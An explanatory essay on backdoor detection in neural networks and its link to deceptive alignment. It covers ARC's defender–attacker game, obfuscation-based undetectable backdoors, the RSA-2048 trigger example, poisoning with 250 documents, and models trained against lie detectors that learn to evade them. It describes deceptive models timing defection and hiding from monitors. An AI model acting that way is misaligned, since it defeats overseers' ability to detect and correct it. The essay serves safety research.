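The functions in the game take n bits as input and output 0 or 1. They all belong to one class that both players know, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker, having seen the trigger, chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
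4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender says whether the input is the trigger.

The defender receives only one of the two functions. It can read that function's whole description and draw more random inputs to test it on. If the attacker cannot find a legal f*, the defender wins on tails. Guessing wins half the time, so a good defence must win nearly always against every attacker.

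The second step makes defence possible. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, defence could fail even for the simple class of functions that output 1 on a single 30-bit password and 0 on everything else. The attacker could let f accept the trigger as its password and let f* accept some other random password, so that the two functions differ on only two of about a billion inputs. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the defender would then receive a function with a random password and a random input that almost certainly doesn't match it. No method could beat guessing, however long it ran, because the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*.

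Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f first. The random trigger x* is almost certainly not f's password, so f outputs 0 on it and f* must output 1. The only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the one with x* as its password. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function outputs 1, and will be wrong in about one in a billion rounds.

### Retraining and voting

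How well an unlimited defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those inputs with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The password functions have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single input either label but none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. A single neuron with a threshold and 999 yes-or-no inputs has a VC dimension of 1,000. ARC notes that the VC dimension of larger networks is similar to their number of parameters.

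Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power wins with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender predicts what f would output on the given input. If the received function outputs something else, the input is probably the trigger. The defender may not have f, but the received function agrees with f almost everywhere, so the defender can train new models on random samples of its outputs and take a majority vote of their predictions.

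Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000 and that f and f* may differ on one input in a million. The proof uses samples of 200,000 examples. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which the two functions differ, and the best possible learning method then errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs. That error rate applies to the trigger because the referee drew it at random after the attacker had fixed f. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more come from contaminated samples is below 0.005%. Summing the failure probabilities gives the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning. A single huge sample would work less well, because it would probably include inputs from which the new model would learn the backdoor.

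When ε is larger, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on a shattered set. Since the class contains every labelling of that set, the attacker can flip the label of the trigger and leave the other labels alone, and the result looks like just another possible original. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the proof gives these limits on what the best defender can achieve against the best attacker:

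| f and f* may differ on | Defender wins at least | Defender wins at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Christiano and colleagues consider a variant of this defence more promising for real backdoors. Instead of training new models, the defender draws one function h at random from the neighbourhood of the function g that it received, with probability proportional to

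P(h) · exp(−m · (rate at which h and g disagree))

where P is a prior over the class and m controls how narrow the neighbourhood is. Since f and f* disagree at a rate of at most ε, replacing one with the other changes the probability of each h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, that factor is about 7.4. So if very few of f's neighbours are wrong about the trigger, few of f*'s neighbours are wrong about it either. The guarantee is slightly weaker than for voting, but one draw is enough, and a defender might approximate it by adding random noise to a network's weights instead of training from scratch.

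### Defending efficiently

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learner, the defender can use that instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which is an independent random table of outputs. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a legal f*, and a defender who always answers "not the trigger" wins. But no efficient learner can predict a random table. The example is contrived, and an efficient program cannot store such tables, so the proof gives all programs access to one enormous random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently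 learnable, and suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

Decision trees are a natural class for which defence is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, reaches a given leaf that is 17 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1% of random inputs therefore reach leaves that are 17 or more checks deep. The defence flags any input that does.

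To see why this catches the trigger, suppose that f and f* differ on fewer than one input in 10 billion. On the trigger, f reaches a leaf labelled 0, say, and f* reaches a leaf labelled 1. The functions then differ on every input that reaches both leaves. If the depths of the two leaves add up to k, those inputs make up at least 1/2ᵏ of the total, so k must be at least 34. The leaf in f is almost certainly at most 16 deep, because the trigger is random with respect to f. The leaf in f* must then be at least 18 deep, so the defender flags the input. This method evaluates one tree once, whereas any learner needs many examples.

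Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it uses how the function computes its output instead of sampling the function elsewhere. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of how such a defence can fail. Write ab for "a and b", and compare two formulas on four bits:

f = x₃x₄

f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

These differ only on the input 1110. Looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of values would not reveal this trigger, because every gate in f* receives each combination on at least an eighth of random inputs. The same pattern works for formulas of any length. With 31 bits, the trigger is one input in about two billion, and it still gives no gate an unusual combination. Ordinary algebra exposes the trigger by simplifying f* to (x₁x₂x₃ or x₃x₄). In the 31-bit version, the term corresponding to x₁x₂x₃ is true for only about one random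 input in a billion, and the trigger is one of those inputs. So a mechanistic defence for formulas may have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it.

### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, some programs resist every efficient rewriting of this sort. An indistinguishability obfuscator hides which of two equivalent, equal-sized programs it started from, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. A slow obfuscator can replace each program with a complete table of its outputs, which is identical for both, but with 300-bit inputs that table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an efficient obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*,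 constructions that rely on such obfuscators remain far from practical.

The proof also needs a pseudorandom function whose key the owner can puncture. A punctured key computes the function on every input except one, and gives no usable information about the output on that input. The standard construction is a tree. A scrambling program turns a secret seed into two new seeds, then turns each of those into two more, and so on. After three rounds there are eight seeds, one for each 3-bit input, and each determines one output. To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands over only the seed for inputs beginning with 0, the seed for inputs beginning with 11, and the seed for 100. These three seeds give every output except the one for 101. With 30-bit inputs, 30 seeds give all but one of about a billion outputs.

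In the proof, the original function f is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with one output bit. Once the attacker knows the trigger, it makes f* by obfuscating a different program, which contains the key punctured at x* and a stored output for x* that is the opposite of the correct one. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart by moving from one to the other in small steps:

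- **From f with a random input to f with x\*.** This changes nothing, since the referee drew x* at random.
- **From the full key to the punctured key with the correct output stored for x\*.** The two programs compute the same function, so the obfuscator hides the change.
- **From the correct stored output to the opposite one.** Someone who holds only the punctured key cannot predict the output on x*, and so cannot tell which of the two is correct.

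An efficient method that distinguished the first situation from the last would also distinguish two neighbouring steps, which would break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function. If both are secure, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against this attacker, even though the trigger is random and the functions differ on only one input. A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is at most polynomial in n and ε is 1/2ⁿ.

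Neural networks can simulate Boolean circuits, so the result also applies to the class of all polynomial-size networks. But like the NP-hardness of verification, it is about the class as a whole, and the attacker picks the network that is hardest to defend.

### Networks that are obfuscated before release

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, used obfuscation to hide a backdoor from an inspector who examines the model before it is used. They assume that an honest supplier trains a network by any method, obfuscates it, and releases the obfuscated version. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest supplier can deliver a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest supplier's model, even with access to all the weights. Seeing some triggered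 inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones.

The paper's construction locks the backdoor with a pseudorandom number. The paper explains that a 3-SAT formula whose solution activated the backdoor would not be enough, because nobody has shown that 3-SAT is hard on average.

The theorem compares backdoored networks only with honest networks that have also gone through the obfuscator. A network taken straight from gradient descent doesn't contain an obfuscated circuit, so someone who compared the dishonest supplier's network with ordinary trained networks could see that it was different, but not whether it contained a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues justify the assumption that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks by pointing out that companies want to protect their intellectual property and training data, but a buyer could still refuse obfuscated models. They restrict the training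 pipeline because they think it unlikely that anyone could plant backdoors that withstand white-box inspection under arbitrary training procedures. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls the obfuscated honest models contrived.

Their result also does not rule out a defence at run time. For classifiers with numerical inputs, the trigger sits in the least significant digits of the input. A defender who replaced those digits with random ones would almost certainly destroy any trigger, without needing to know whether there was one. The honest model's outputs would hardly change if the model were smooth, meaning that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. ARC describes an earlier defence of this kind, which averages a model's outputs over random changes to the input. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the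 wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt might remove it, but no smoothness condition guarantees that the honest answer would stay the same.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives defences that remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a defender knows that a clean model would be close to linear, and that the suspect model is accurate on average. If the suspect model outputs 8 on input 2 and 26 on input 8, a clean model should output 17 on input 5, whatever the suspect model outputs there. The paper's algorithm for linear functions queries the suspect model at pairs of random points, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples times the number of input variables. The defender needs to know the form of the clean function, and nobody has a comparably simple description of what a clean language model computes.

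### What carries over to deceptive alignment

In the analogy with deceptive alignment that motivates the game, f represents a fully cooperative model, f* represents a deceptively aligned one, and the attacker's distribution represents the training data.

An unlimited defender can win if ε, the fraction of inputs on which a deceptive model behaves differently from a cooperative one, is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. ARC argues that ε should be this small because training would remove any difference that appeared on more than a tiny fraction of training inputs. The argument is rough, since it assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the two are about the same size, training only rules out values of ε above roughly 1 over the VC dimension, and the defence needs ε to be well below that.

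ARC admits, however, that the retraining defence seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. In the game, the trigger is random, so a retrained model has no particular reason to give a wrong output on it. A deceptively aligned model would choose when to defect by reasoning about whether it was still in training, so its triggers would not be random. Suppose the model defects once it sees that the year is 2032, and the defender retrains copies on its outputs for ordinary inputs. If ordinary training tends to produce models that reason this way, the copies may also defect in 2032. Their vote would then match the suspect model's output, and the defender would accept the input. ARC adds that other ways of favouring "normal" functions may have the same problem, because deceptive strategies could be deeper and more general than honest ones.

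The negative theorem also transfers poorly, for a different reason. ARC doubts that ordinary training would produce the theorem's construction and worries instead about informal obfuscation, which has something like only one of the two properties the theorem relies on.

In the proof, no efficient algorithm can predict the correct output on the trigger, because f is pseudorandom and no efficient learner can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Informal obfuscation doesn't provide this property. Gradient descent did learn whatever an ordinary trained network computes, so a retrained copy should usually predict the network's output well on random inputs. An efficient defender with enough computing power to train many copies could then probably win the game as stated. This suggests that, for ordinary networks, non-random triggers are a bigger obstacle for the defender than obfuscation.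 It isn't a proof, because the theorem about learners requires a learner that works for every function in the class and on every distribution.

The other property is that no efficient algorithm can recover how the program works. People's failure to read trained networks is weak evidence that the networks have this property. If 1,000 equations that each give the value of one variable are replaced with 1,000 random sums of those equations, nobody could read the values off the coefficients, but a computer can recover them all in about a second by elimination. Read's formula is another example, because it defeats a natural test but simple algebra undoes it. Cryptographers trust an obfuscator because breaking it would mean solving problems that many people have tried and failed to solve. Nobody has shown that finding a trigger in an ordinary trained network would solve such a problem.

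This doesn't show that trained networks can be read efficiently either, since we can lack a hardness proof and still have no efficient algorithm. But a defender may not need to read the whole network. The defence for decision trees uses only the depth of one leaf. Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence could similarly spot the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is no longer in training, which would be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. Such a defence wouldn't depend on retrained copies behaving differently from the original. Decision trees are the main case in which they have found one.

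ARC therefore proposes changing the game to bring it closer to deceptive alignment. One variant requires the attacker to learn the original function from a dataset. Another lets the attacker choose the trigger, if it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third limits the attacker's computing power, and a fourth gives the defender a record of the attacker's computation, as a substitute for watching the model train.

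## When a worst-case standard is needed

A defence that works against every possible attacker is harder to build than one that works on typical models, and it may not exist. Whether developers need the stronger defence depends on how much harm a single failure can do and on who or what shaped the model.

### Low and high stakes

Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance in training is not enough for a powerful AI system, because such a system could quickly cause irreversible damage. Developers would need to know that it never fails too badly, even in situations unlike its training. He thought this difficulty was one of the most likely reasons aligning AI built with existing machine learning methods might prove impossible.

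Christiano wants worst-case guarantees only against what he calls malign failures, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He does not ask for them against benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that builds on his proposals, benign failures are acceptable, and so is a model that does nothing interesting.

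In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes when average performance would be enough. The stakes are low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources before retraining corrects them.

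His formal version limits the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to roughly

ρ · k · √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. If one decision can cost at most $1 and k is 100, the loss over a million decisions is about $100,000, or 10 cents each. Over 100 million decisions it is about $1 million, or 1 cent each. Future inputs don't have to resemble past ones, because the system keeps learning from the new ones. But if a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit for the first million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is no protection at all.

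Theorists have proved limits of this kind only for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Christiano argues informally that similar limits should hold for neural networks.

AI can be dangerous even when no single action has high stakes. Christiano imagines a world in which any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could do great harm there if people did not understand the steps. Daniel Ziegler, who has worked on making language models more reliable, describes the same difficulty in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), saying it can be very hard to look at an action and tell whether it was good.

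*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting high-stakes if catastrophically bad outcomes are possible. Ordinary testing can support a guarantee in such a setting only if people use the system much less than they tested it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains this with a simple model. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of failing on every use, every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, and the system passes N tests. The probability that it fails at least once in the next M uses is then M/(N + M + 1).

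A deceptive model that could not tell tests from real use might misbehave at random, but rarely enough that it could pass the tests. At the best rate for this strategy, it would pass all the tests and later misbehave with probability (N/(N + M))^(N/M) · M/(N + M). The table gives both probabilities for a system that faces one million tests.

| Uses after testing | Chance that a system which passed has a random failure | Chance that a deceptive model passes and later misbehaves |
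|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 50% | 25% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 99% |

The first column of probabilities is pessimistic because it gives no special weight to the possibility that the system never fails. Both columns also assume that tests look exactly like real use, which is optimistic. A model that recognised real use could pass any number of tests and misbehave afterwards.

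### The factors of RSA-2048

Adversarial training is an attempt to find such behaviour before release. Developers train a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then train the model to behave well on them. Christiano points out that the search may stop too early. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The adversary finds 20 failures in 12 days but needs 34 years to find 30. If the model encounters a million times as many situations after release as the adversary tried, about 20 more failures will appear.

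Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on a system meant to continue stories without describing injuries. The system's filter cut the failure rate on random samples roughly a thousandfold, but adversarial training only about doubled the effort people needed to find a failing input. Average-case reliability was therefore much easier to improve than worst-case reliability.

Christiano also gave an example of a failure that no feasible search would find. His hypothetical model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number, from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody has published.

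Factoring, like computing discrete logarithms, is much harder than checking the answer. A computer can multiply two proposed factors of RSA-2048 almost instantly, but no known method could find them in a reasonable time on existing machines.

An adversary could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce the input that triggers the bad behaviour. It could not search in small steps either, because the model behaves equally well whether a number is nearly right or completely wrong. Adversarial training would therefore never penalise the behaviour. Years later someone might factor the number, perhaps with a large quantum computer, and publish the factors where the model could read them.

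*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a general class of conditions that are easier to check than to meet. A condition based on the date, as in Hilton's 2032 example, is a milder case because an adversary can write a false date into a prompt. However, the condition could depend on stronger evidence, such as many consistent news reports.

Christiano's proposed remedy lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. The adversary could submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would judge how the model would respond. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. The descriptions need restrictions, since any model would fail on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Some descriptions may also be impossible to satisfy. A model could misbehave only on inputs whose SHA-512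 hash, a 512-bit scrambled summary of the input, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect that such an input exists, but nobody has proved it, so an overseer could not be sure that any input fits the description.

The RSA-2048 example defeats methods that must produce the bad input, but not inspection of the weights. A network with a dedicated circuit for this check would have to store RSA-2048 in some form, and an inspector who found the number could guess its purpose. Hiding the check would require a technique such as the obfuscation in ARC's proof. The example relies only on the difficulty of factoring, which is a much weaker assumption than obfuscation requires, but it also supports a weaker conclusion.

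The example also doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a model. Christiano calls it "simple but silly". Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for checking for these factors, and a deceptive model could more easily use the date as its trigger. Adversarial training might make triggers that are harder to find more likely, though, because it removes only those the adversary can find. A model capable of deliberate deception would not need a dedicated circuit either. It could have learned about RSA-2048 from its training text and could do the multiplication with a calculator, so an inspector would have to recognise the plan itself.

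### Six reasons for assuming the worst

People often defend worst-case standards for reasons other than the possibility of a hidden trigger. Shlegeris's 2021 essay distinguishes six reasons for assuming that things will go badly, and only some of them make a hardness theorem relevant.

| Reason | Example | What a hardness theorem adds |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | A misaligned model plans around its overseers | A limit on what any efficient defence can do |
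| Most of the available options are bad | Most models that training could find are deceptive | Nothing, unless it covers the models that training produces |
| You want a solution that works in general | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | Proof that some further assumption is necessary |
| You want to work where you can make the most difference | Someone who thinks disaster unlikely prepares for unusually bad cases | Nothing |
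| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | Nothing, unless the unlikely event is an attack |
| People are usually too optimistic | A project takes longer than planned | Nothing |

The fifth reason is that individually unlikely problems add up. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%, so fixing each of them may be worthwhile. This reason has nothing to do with computational hardness.

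Shlegeris says that alignment researchers often confuse the danger of facing an adversary with the danger of having a bad set of options. A misaligned model would look for any gap in its overseers' defences, so blocking most of its strategies achieves little. Gradient descent does not search for dangerous models, so if half the models it might produce were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one, however bad the others were.

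Worst-case hardness theorems cannot be used to estimate how often training produces a deceptive model. They may be relevant to whether anyone could detect such a model once training has produced one, because the detector then faces an opponent.

ARC is interested in worst-case methods largely because it wants general results. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that he wants to avoid severe misalignment whatever turns out to be true about how networks learn and generalise. He therefore looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of failure, and admits that this is a much higher bar. A proof that covered every network would give this assurance without a theory of training. When a theorem rules out such a proof, researchers need something more, such as the information that ARC hopes to record during training.

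Commenters on Shlegeris's essay suggested that worst-case analysis has another advantage, in that the worst case is often easier to reason about than a realistic distribution. One commenter objected that this depends on the field, since solving a machine learning problem under worst-case assumptions is usually impossible.

### Malicious trainers and poisoned data

In the theorems about backdoors and obfuscation, the attacker can run any efficient algorithm, set every weight and choose a random secret. Four things might shape a real model adversarially: a malicious trainer, someone who poisons the training data, training that rewards evading a detector, and the model's own reasoning about its training. They differ greatly in how much of the theoretical attacker's power they have.

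A malicious trainer has nearly all the freedom to choose weights that worst-case results assume. A company that sells a finished model can replace the weights after training using only ordinary computers. Its main constraint is that the weights must resemble an honest supplier's, and buyers could tighten that constraint by asking to observe the training.

An attacker who poisons training data can choose only some of the text a model trains on, and gradient descent still sets the weights. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, where attackers can edit it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models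 from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each combination and measured how unpredictable the generated text became when they added the trigger.

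The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. An increase of 50 on the study's measure indicates a successful attack, and the backdoored models ended training with increases above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

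When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. However, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they note that more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned data.

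The study shows that an attacker with very little control over training can plant a trigger, but not that the trigger is hidden in the cryptographic sense. Nobody will find a trigger of 10 random tokens by trying inputs, but someone who can read the weights has far more information, and the attacker does not control how gradient descent stores the trigger in them.

To get cryptographic protection, the attacker would have to teach the model a cipher, probably through a written description, since examples of the cipher's inputs and outputs would not be enough. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

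### Training against a detector

Developers can also create adversarial pressure by accident. If they penalise a model whenever a detector flags it as deceptive, the model can improve its score by becoming honest or by avoiding detection.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and trained a detector on 5% of them. The detector then helped to label the rest, as if assisting human labellers who preferred lies they did not notice. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a third of a model's lies, lying earns the same average as honesty, since 2 · ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Above that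 rate, lying earns more than honesty only if the model can make its lies harder to detect.

Some of the resulting models evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the same training method produced honest models. A method that trained only on the fixed examples, without generating new answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Training started from a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, which may have helped.

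Cundy and Gleave also cite Baker and colleagues, who penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning and found that the model changed its reasoning in ways that avoided the penalty. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that concealment can also emerge in a realistic coding task, where cheating arises without direct rewards for harmful output.

These findings support the worry that training can favour concealment, but the concealment is much weaker than in the theorems, because a model trained against a detector only has to fool that detector. It can learn to do so gradually, since each small drop in the detector's score increases the reward, whereas a partly learned cipher brings no reward. In Cundy and Gleave's evaluation, the detector read the original model's internal activity rather than the newly trained model's, so the results do not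 show that the trained weights became harder to inspect.

Developers can therefore keep some detectors out of training and use them only as checks. Suppose one candidate model in ten is deceptive, and such a detector catches 95% of deceptive models without flagging honest ones. If developers discard whatever it flags, about 0.6% of the remaining models are deceptive. Discarding a few models selects for undetected deception much less strongly than training against the detector for thousands of steps.

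The protection weakens if developers keep changing their methods until the check passes. Christiano warned in 2018 that many rounds of selection might remove only the failures that researchers can understand. He recommended treating a potential catastrophe found by such a check as a near miss and seriously reworking the project, unless the developers had great confidence in their tools.

### A model that reasons about its own training

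A deceptively aligned model would have less control over its weights than a malicious trainer, but more choice of trigger than the attacker in ARC's game, whose trigger is drawn at random. It could choose any condition it could recognise, including one that nobody yet knows how to meet, such as being shown the factors of RSA-2048. Unlike a normal cryptographic backdoor, this trigger does not require anyone to keep a secret, because the model does not know the factors either.

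A model's computing power depends on how developers use it. A model that only answers questions can do as much computation as fits in its answers, while one that runs code can use standard cryptographic software. Neither can directly rewrite its own weights, but either can influence them through its behaviour in training, since gradient descent changes a model little if it already performs well. That might be enough to preserve a hidden goal, but it is a crude way to build an obfuscated program, which requires exact control over every part.

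If developers let a model write training code or select data for its successor, the model would have the powers of a malicious trainer or a data poisoner. The theorems about such attackers would then apply to the successor.

### Bad inputs that nobody planted

Ordinary networks also fail on worst-case inputs when nobody has interfered with their training. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

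Attackers find such changes with the same method developers use for training, except that they keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. Researchers have written roughly 9,000 papers on the problem, and Carlini says progress on a standard test stalled for four years. He describes one defence, published at a leading security conference, that seemed to withstand attack because following the gradient made the classifier more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

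*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) reports that even systems with superhuman ability in one domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable. Users or outsiders with a motive can exploit these weaknesses after release, so a developer may need worst-case robustness even if nobody tampered with the model.

The ease of these attacks is evidence that the failures of trained networks are not, by default, cryptographically hidden. A slight change to a pixel slightly changes the classifier's confidence, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. If the bad inputs were as hard to find as the factors of RSA-2048, the loss would be flat around them and the attacks would fail.

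This evidence covers only the bad inputs that attackers have found. A network could have thousands of easily found weaknesses and one well-hidden trigger. The weaknesses might make the trigger harder to notice, because an inspector searching for bad inputs would keep finding accidental ones.

The evidence is also weaker for language models. An attacker must choose discrete tokens, so it cannot simply follow a gradient, and it is hard to write a formula for something like "never gives instructions for building a bomb". Carlini says he could determine in two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but doubts anyone can do the same for a language model. When a search of a language model finds no attack, the model might be robust or the search might be poor.

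Carlini argues that adversaries are useful even to people who worry only about accidents, because if someone deliberately trying to make a model fail cannot do it, random chance will not either. The RSA-2048 model is an exception, because every attacker could fail to trigger it today, but the factors could still trigger it later if they are published.

### Objections to the standard

Carlini warns alignment researchers against choosing a problem that includes all of adversarial robustness, because he thinks they would fail. His own field assumed an attacker who could read the whole model and change any pixel, and he suspects this made the problem too hard. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay objected more broadly that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, while methods based on realistic assumptions may keep working as AI advances. Another replied that some worst-case goals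 are modest, perhaps including not deliberately killing people.

Developers can also limit the harm a failure can do instead of meeting the worst-case standard. If a person has to approve every payment an AI agent makes, a rare failure leads to a rejected payment instead of an emptied account. Average performance may then be enough, as long as the person can recognise a bad payment. Approval helps much less when the danger comes from many small actions that nobody understands.

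Christiano gives another reason why models trained by gradient descent may be easier to inspect than arbitrary ones. Training makes a part of a network capable only if that part is active during training. A malign failure needs capable behaviour, so it must reuse parts that were active on the training data, perhaps for a different purpose. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on what those parts do on ordinary inputs, without having to produce the input that triggers the failure. In the networks of the hardness theorems, the dangerous part is written by hand, so it can stay inactive until a trigger input arrives.

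He called the argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. Souly and colleagues' backdoors do not contradict it, because their models were trained on the trigger and it takes no intelligence to produce gibberish. A poisoned model that pursues a complicated plan after its trigger would be a harder test. Souly and colleagues left that behaviour, among others, for later work.

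## Random networks, and the step from random to trained

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained networks, so ARC starts with networks whose weights are independent random numbers. It wants to predict such a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to sample, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every architecture and every degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well, on average over the random weights, as sampling with the same amount of computation.

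### What counts as mechanistic

A mechanistic estimator works from the weights and never assumes that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition beyond this, and offers an example from number theory. Each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

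Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers, scoring even as +1 and odd as −1, and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores balance and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's, so the surplus of 40 shifts its estimate by only 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03.

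The presumption could be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance in the long run, but not that they are unrelated to each other. ARC holds that when such a presumption fails, there is a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's best-developed estimator, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), handles multilayer perceptrons. It passes a description of the input distribution through the network one layer at a time, instead of passing individual inputs through. The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero.

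If a neuron computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, then z has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After the ReLU, the mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and the average square is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. These values come from exact formulas, without sampling.

The approximation begins in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, which is independent of z, and a third neuron subtracts the second neuron's ReLU output from the first's. The third neuron's input has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were normally distributed, the third neuron's ReLU would output 0.329 on average. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is off because the input is not normal; for instance, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Adding the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes about a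 third of the error.

That is a poor result, and about 120 samples would match the estimate that uses only the mean and variance. But the method improves with width, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly normal. If 256 independent neurons fed the third neuron, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, the error would fall from 17% to about 0.04%. Sampling would need roughly 14 million inputs to do as well. Real networks suit the method less well, because neurons in the same layer share inputs and so are correlated.

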